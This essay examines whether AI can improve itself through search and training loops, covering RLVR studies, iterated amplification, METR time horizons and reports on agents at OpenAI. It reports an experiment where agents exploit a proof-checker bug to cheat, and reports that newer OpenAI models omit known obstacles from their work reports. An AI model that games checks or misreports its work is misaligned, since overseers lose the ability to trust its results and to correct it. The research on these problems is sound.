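Improvement also slowed in a predictable way. Each tenfold increase in training computing added about 500 Elo points until the program played perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago. Adding one row and one column to a Hex board multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. If that pattern continued, perfect play on a 19-by-19 board would take about 280 million times as much computing as on a 9-by-9 board.

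### Splitting open-ended questions

Few important questions have rules that determine the right answer. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a version of the loop for questions without such rules. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person works on harder questions with copies of the improved model.

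For example, someone deciding whether a city should build a bridge could ask separately about traffic, cost and alternative routes. If every question splits into ten and training preserves everything, an answer after six rounds would draw on the work of answering a million small questions. Genewein and colleagues describe the method as a possible way to increase an AI's abilities while keeping it aligned with what people want. People oversee the small steps, so the final answer needs no automatic verifier, but the question must be one that can be split into smaller ones.

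Christiano and his colleagues tested the training method on five computational problems, including finding the shortest route through a network. The model learned to solve them without seeing the correct answers. However, the problems were split by a program instead of a person, and the researchers already knew how each one should be divided.

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve complex problems through small, separate pieces of work. In 2021, OpenAI tried something like it on whole books, using a model that summarised short sections and then summarised the summaries until one remained. The results matched the quality of human summaries for about 5% of the books, and they often read like lists of events. A detail in chapter two may matter only because of what happens in chapter thirty, so someone summarising chapter two on its own can't tell whether to include it.

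In 2023 the research organisation Ought had more success with questions about scientific papers. Splitting the work into steps raised a model's accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial from 25% to 65%. The relevant facts were probably in a few passages, which makes this kind of question easy to divide. Ought's researchers also examined the model's mistakes and revised the steps by hand, so the model didn't decide how to divide the work itself.

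Splitting an argument can also hide a mistake. In experiments that Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020, people debated physics questions in front of a judge. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from plausible steps, and the honest debater could be sure it was wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

These results suggest that splitting a question works well when each part makes sense by itself and somebody can check it. They are discouraging for problems with many interlocking parts, where Bostrom expects quality to matter most.

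### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers of language models use a simpler form of the loop, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model makes perhaps eight attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model usually gets a single score for a whole answer, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search compared alternatives at every move.

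Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training adds ability or only makes existing answers more frequent. They counted the problems a model solved at its first attempt, and those it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The larger number gives an estimate of which problems the model can solve at all. For one model with seven billion parameters, the results on competition problems it had not trained on were:

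| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first attempt, but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. On another set of 30 problems, the untrained model eventually solved 23, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The pattern was similar in programming, where a trained model solved 20 problems and the untrained model solved all but one of them.

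Lucky guesses could explain some of the untrained model's success. Answers in the AIME, the competition those 30 problems came from, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues read the model's solutions to the hardest problems and found that most of these problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

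Other work supports their view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. When given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved them all. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) repeatedly rewrote parts of an untrained model's answers, favouring versions to which the model assigned high probability. This method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics without any training, but each answer took more computing.

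On this evidence, reinforcement learning turns the results of many attempts into a better first attempt, much as distillation did in Go, but it does so incompletely. Yue and colleagues tried six training methods, and the model trained with the best one still scored more than 40 percentage points lower on its first attempt than the untrained model did with 256 attempts.

### When answers become too alike

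Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the shrinking range hides real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. The problem is already within reach, but further training on it can make the model's answers more alike, so that rare solutions to other problems disappear.

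Some problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Most of the benefit came early in training. On two difficult tests, increasing the number of passes through the training problems from five to 20 raised first-attempt success from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered success within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

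When Chen and colleagues concentrated training on problems the model rarely or never solved, its success rate within 256 attempts no longer fell below the untrained model's. But the improvement was at most 0.4 percentage points on three of the four tests, and the ten-point rise on the fourth came from only three extra problems out of 30.

A model that fails to solve a problem in 256 attempts may still be able to solve it. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, all 256 fail 77% of the time. Training that raises the chance to one in 50 would make the problem seem newly solvable, even though the model could occasionally solve it before.

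*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees that training is most likely to remove a model's ability to solve problems it already solves only rarely. It proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems and training harder only where correct answers are already common. This protects the range of problems the model can solve but does not extend it.

### When every attempt fails

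A model can't learn from a successful attempt until it makes one. In the usual training method, each attempt's score is compared with the others in its group:

learning signal = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a signal of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the signal is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, even though problems it can't yet solve are the ones it most needs to learn from.

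Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to get around this. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve, trained the model on worked solutions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the success rate within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point.

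Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers could solve a wider range of problems. Methods like this are good for passing on existing quality, but a company at the frontier may have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

Partial credit is one way to train a model without a teacher. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started with a four-billion-parameter model that could not solve any of a family of artificial programming puzzles in 128 attempts. It trained the model in stages, at first rewarding programs that passed only some of the tests, and the model eventually solved all of the puzzles. This is the clearest example here of reinforcement learning adding an ability, but the puzzles were similar enough for one strategy to work on many of them, and the training depended on being able to score incomplete solutions.

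Chen and colleagues used another signal, penalising failures even when every attempt in the group failed. This pushes the model away from its usual wrong answers, which helps only if some of the answers it gives instead are right.

### What counts as a new ability

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that the question "still remains under debate". They suggest that both sides may be describing the same process in different subjects. Training on hard problems extends what a model can do, but prolonged training on them makes it forget easier ones. The gain is visible in an unfamiliar subject, where the model has little to forget, but the losses can hide it in mathematics, which most models have already been trained on extensively.

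One experiment tested this explanation on networks that recognise handwritten digits. A network that had seen some digits much more often than others at first improved when trained on the rare ones, then got worse as it forgot the common ones. A network that started from random settings, as AlphaGo Zero did, didn't forget digits in this way. Recognising digits is far simpler than reasoning, so the experiment illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

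*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sceptics, concluding that training changes which answers a model gives but largely not how it represents arithmetic errors. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports more mixed results. Short training mostly taught its model to format its answers correctly, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the scoring ignored format.

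The two sides may also disagree less than it seems, because making existing answers more frequent can itself create an ability. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model has a 10% chance of finding the right idea for each. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, it will complete the proof in about 35% of attempts. The model could already find each idea before this training, but it completed the proof too rarely to be considered able to prove the theorem.

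This doesn't help when a step requires an idea the model never produces. Most of these studies used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show whether much larger models trained for much longer have the same limits.

### When nobody can check the answer

The loop works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI can invent many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers check out, and use them to train its successor. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asks how anybody could do the same for running a company successfully for decades. The data don't exist, and each trial would take that long.

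Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. He thinks AI could use subjects with plenty of feedback to develop a better way of learning, and then need only a little human data to master other subjects. This would avoid having to build a verifier for every subject, but only if the learning method carries over. Sceptics doubt that a method developed entirely in digital environments would work as well in the physical world.

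Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models repeatedly trained on their own unfiltered output stop improving and may degenerate. Search can prevent this by supplying better answers than the model's own to train on, but only if there is a reliable way to check that they are better.

Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evaluation problem". Developers need tests that give frequent, detailed feedback on general intelligence and still work when the system is better than the people who wrote the tests. Existing tests soon become too easy. People also can't compare a superhuman answer with their own, or read enough answers to judge them quickly.

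A powerful search is also a search for mistakes in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents attempted increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If developers had used the accepted proofs as training data, they would have taught the next model to cheat on its first attempt.

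One possible solution is to have AI systems set problems for each other or compete directly, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. But beating an opponent at a particular game isn't the same as being more intelligent in general. Another possible solution is to measure progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Those are harder to exploit, but the results arrive slowly and are difficult to interpret.

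### From speed to quality

AlphaGo Zero gives some support to Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. It is a small example of speed producing quality, because it started with no skill and fast search gave it a network that could choose strong moves in a single pass. It also shows quality producing speed, since that single pass replaced a long search by an earlier program.

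The loop would help the mathematician stuck at step 37 if her search eventually succeeded. An emulation of her running at a million times human speed could do a century of work in under an hour, find the idea, and practise until she saw similar ideas immediately. If no amount of searching would produce the idea, she would have nothing to practise. The abstraction barrier, if it exists, would leave models trained on human writing in the same position.

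This doesn't refute Bostrom, because indirect reach includes every method of building a better mind. The fast mathematician could also redesign her own brain, run new experiments, or try a different kind of AI. But whichever method she chose, she would need to be able to tell whether the new mind was better. She could test it on problems whose answers she could check, just as weaker mathematicians can use a proof checker to confirm a proof they couldn't have found. On questions where she had no such test, she could spend ten thousand subjective years building minds that agreed with her more persuasively but had no better judgment.

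## How do today's language models compare with people on speed, breadth, numbers and quality?

Language models write faster than people and know about more subjects, and companies run thousands of copies of them at once. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that AI is therefore already superintelligent. In his view, models have added roughly human-level language and pattern recognition to the speed and memory that computers had before 2022. He thinks they may never be much better than the most thoughtful people at judgment or intuition, because people may already be close to the best possible. That is a guess, but we can compare the rest of his argument with recent measurements.

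### Words per minute

People silently read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute and speak at about 150. An average typist types around 50, and composing new text is slower. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a model that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 2,250 words a minute. That is 15 times as fast as speech and 45 times as fast as typing, and specialised chips can run some models many times faster.

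In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly easy to guess. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for activities as different as playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. Counted the same way, a model writing 50 tokens a second produces about 190 bits a second.

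This comparison probably overstates the model's speed advantage. A person may think for an hour before typing a sentence, but the estimate counts only the sentence. Reasoning models write out much of their thinking, so they may produce 20,000 tokens to reach a one-word answer.

Models have a larger advantage in reading, because they can process many tokens of a text at the same time. Smith says an AI can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes. A person reading 40 hours a week would need about 14 weeks to read 1,000 papers of 8,000 words each. But those eight million words wouldn't fit in most context windows, so an operator would have to divide the papers among many copies of the model and combine their summaries. Part of the advantage would then come from the number of copies rather than their speed.

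### Time to finish a task

A model's writing speed doesn't tell us how soon somebody has a usable result. A person usually has to check the work, and the model has to try again if it is wrong. If the attempts are independent and the checks are reliable,

average time to a correct result = (time per attempt + time per check) ÷ chance of success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, gives realistic success rates. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied greatly with the kind of work.

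Suppose a task takes a person three hours. An agent takes 20 minutes to attempt it, and a person takes 30 minutes to check each attempt. OpenAI's success rates would then give these results:

| Kind of work | Success without help | Average attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.3 | 63 minutes |
| All two- to four-hour tasks | 46% | 2.2 | 109 minutes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 2.9 | 143 minutes |
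| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 4 | 200 minutes |

A single attempt by the agent is nine times as fast as a person, but the whole process is at most about three times as fast, and in the last row it is slower. Even then it saves the person time, because they spend two hours on four checks instead of three hours doing the task. The savings shrink if the agent keeps making the same mistake or if the person misses one.

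### More subjects than any expert

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. When it came out in January 2025, every model tested scored below 10%. McFadyen and colleagues later used a sample of 100 questions, without multiple-choice options or internet access. In a single long attempt, a model answered 42% correctly, and newer models may well do better.

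No single person is a fair comparison for a language model on a test that covers many subjects. Suppose a test has the same number of questions in each of 100 subjects, and a specialist can answer 60% of the questions in her own subject and 2% of the rest. She would score about 2.6%. A panel of 100 such specialists, one for each subject, would score 60%. A model that scores 42% would do far better than any member of the panel but worse than the panel as a whole.

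The organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the exam overstates the advantage of specialists over those models. The specialists also wrote the questions, so each could presumably answer her own. A fairer test would use new questions chosen without regard to whether models could answer them, and would give the specialists a few days and access to a library.

Models owe much of their breadth to the amount of text they are trained on. A person who read for eight hours a day for 50 years would get through about two billion words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 5,000 times as many words. Naam points out that even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do. Models have more knowledge than any specialist partly because computers can process text so fast, but they appear to learn less from each page.

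### Six agents for every researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, states that before June 2026 the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives later figures from the November report. By October, the ratio had reached 5.7 agent-days per researcher per day. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

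The article also describes a survey of 101 of OpenAI's research staff, whose median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's members to keep their coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. At 5.7 agent-days each, the six would have about 34 agent-days of help every day, which would replace four colleagues. So it takes between eight and nine agent-days to replace one day of a person's work. This is a rough calculation from people's opinions, but it suggests that counting each agent as a researcher overstates how much agents contribute.

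The staff also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training said all of these ideas came from people. Some working on the first stage of training had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

Human attention limits how much a company can gain from more agents. If 5.7 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second for eight hours, they would produce about six million words, which would take one person 53 working days to read. Agents often write less than that because they pause while programs run, and nobody needs to read everything they write, but somebody has to decide which parts to read. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully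 needed a person to intervene at least once. Naam notes that in Anthropic's data, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

An agent's work is harder to review if its report leaves out problems. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

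### METR's time horizon

METR compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon is based on how long people take, a model with a 40-hour horizon might finish a 40-hour task in one hour, or fail after five minutes.

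METR has people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time people take to do a task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is 40 hours and β is 0.6, the model completes about 77% of ten-hour tasks and 23% of 160-hour tasks. It completes 80% of tasks that take people about eight hours, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

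Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), Faisal cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

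Such long horizons are uncertain partly because nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR therefore has few human attempts to average and must estimate the time for tasks that no person completed.

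ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for some of this uncertainty. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version.

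But METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. They would finish sooner than ordinary participants, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they should. Such a bias could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it without more data from METR.

The same proportional increase in the length of tasks a model can do also takes more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. A model that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but getting from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder, although both are tenfold increases.

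### The same agents on real work

Agents have much shorter time horizons on the tasks that AI companies' own researchers give them. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts that extend METR's trend give 80% horizons 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

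Using an 80% success rate makes the gap look larger than it would at 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably two or three hours. A 40-hour working week is only about 13 to 20 times that.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how METR measures human time. Naam notes that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are such experts, although an AI classifier estimated how long their tasks would take a person. Real requests are also less clear than test questions. Neither set of tasks gives a single time horizon for a model, because a task's difficulty depends on more than its length.

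### Where the strong results are

The best evidence of superhuman reasoning comes from mathematics, where a proof checker or an expert can check an answer. OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem would be the strongest example if mathematicians confirm it. Smith gives more modest examples from the Erdős problems. In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped get about 100 of them marked as solved, mostly by finding published solutions, which is mainly an advantage in reading and memory. But in at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human help.

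The UK's AI Security Institute has found strong results in computer security, where success is also easy to recognise. It tests models on simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was the first model to complete both networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and a model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Completing the chain takes more than speed, since a model has to keep track of what it has learned and choose its next step accordingly.

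Recent acceleration in AI progress may be concentrated in subjects like programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster improvement on three measures that rely mainly on those two subjects, and cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. But METR measured that progress by scores on well-specified tests, and outsiders can't check the data.

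### Two papers and their authors

Research often requires people to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on this kind of work, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of each paper. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would grade conference submissions.

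The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers. They gave overall scores of two out of six to one paper and one out of six to the other. The highest score on any criterion was three out of four, for the originality of the first paper. The authors thought the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled, and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

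In both runs the agent spent less than half of its $3,000 and stopped with hours to spare, so a lack of time or money can't explain the failures. It proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small datasets that it had chosen by hand or invented. Within ten hours it had given up its most ambitious aims in both projects, and it never fundamentally changed its approach after that.

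AI reviewers also gave the agent useful criticism. They never recommended accepting its drafts, and they pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agent made poor use of this criticism, mostly adding caveats to its existing results instead of doing better experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared, so a fault in the first software probably doesn't explain them. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own methods. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. These rejections weren't close, though, and both sets of authors were confident in their scores.

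Stronger models have come out since, but there is some evidence that the weakness remains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an account of METR's November tests, in which models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

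In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but, in everyday use, has great difficulty working out what a user wants. This is one reviewer's impression. A model that misreads a request can do a lot of fast, skilful work on the wrong problem.

### How to tell reasoning from speed and retries

To help measure how much models gain from repeated attempts, McFadyen and colleagues let them submit up to 999 answers to each question. In one condition, the models learned whether each answer was right (or, on the medical questions, received partial credit). In the other, they learned only that the computer had saved it. If a model does much better in the first condition, its extra success depends on somebody else recognising the right answer. Feedback on correctness made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench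 Pro, a test of software repairs.

Researchers can compare reasoning across model generations by giving an old model and a new one the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually solved more tasks at large token budgets, including harder ones, so at least some of their progress comes from using tokens better. A small budget can hide this improvement. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam typically allow about 64,000 tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed five million.

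Another useful measurement would be how many more tokens a model needs for tasks that take experts longer. Suppose it needs 100,000 tokens for tasks that take experts an hour. If its only advantage is speed, it should need about a million for tasks that take them ten hours of similar thinking. If it needs only 300,000, it is probably solving the longer tasks in fewer steps than the experts do. If it still fails with ten million, it probably lacks an ability that more speed won't provide.

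Researchers also need to separate reasoning from memory. They could use questions whose answers nobody has published, and give human experts the same sources as the model and months instead of hours to answer. If the experts then do as well as the model, it was ahead because it was faster or had read more. If they still can't match it, better reasoning is a much more likely explanation.

Researchers could extend Kirgis and colleagues' approach in the same way, by giving an agent one, ten and 100 times the original budget on the same unpublished question and asking the authors to grade the results without knowing which was which. If the grades didn't improve with a larger budget, the agent's judgment would be the likely limit. The main obstacle is that an expert needs days to assess each paper, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two.
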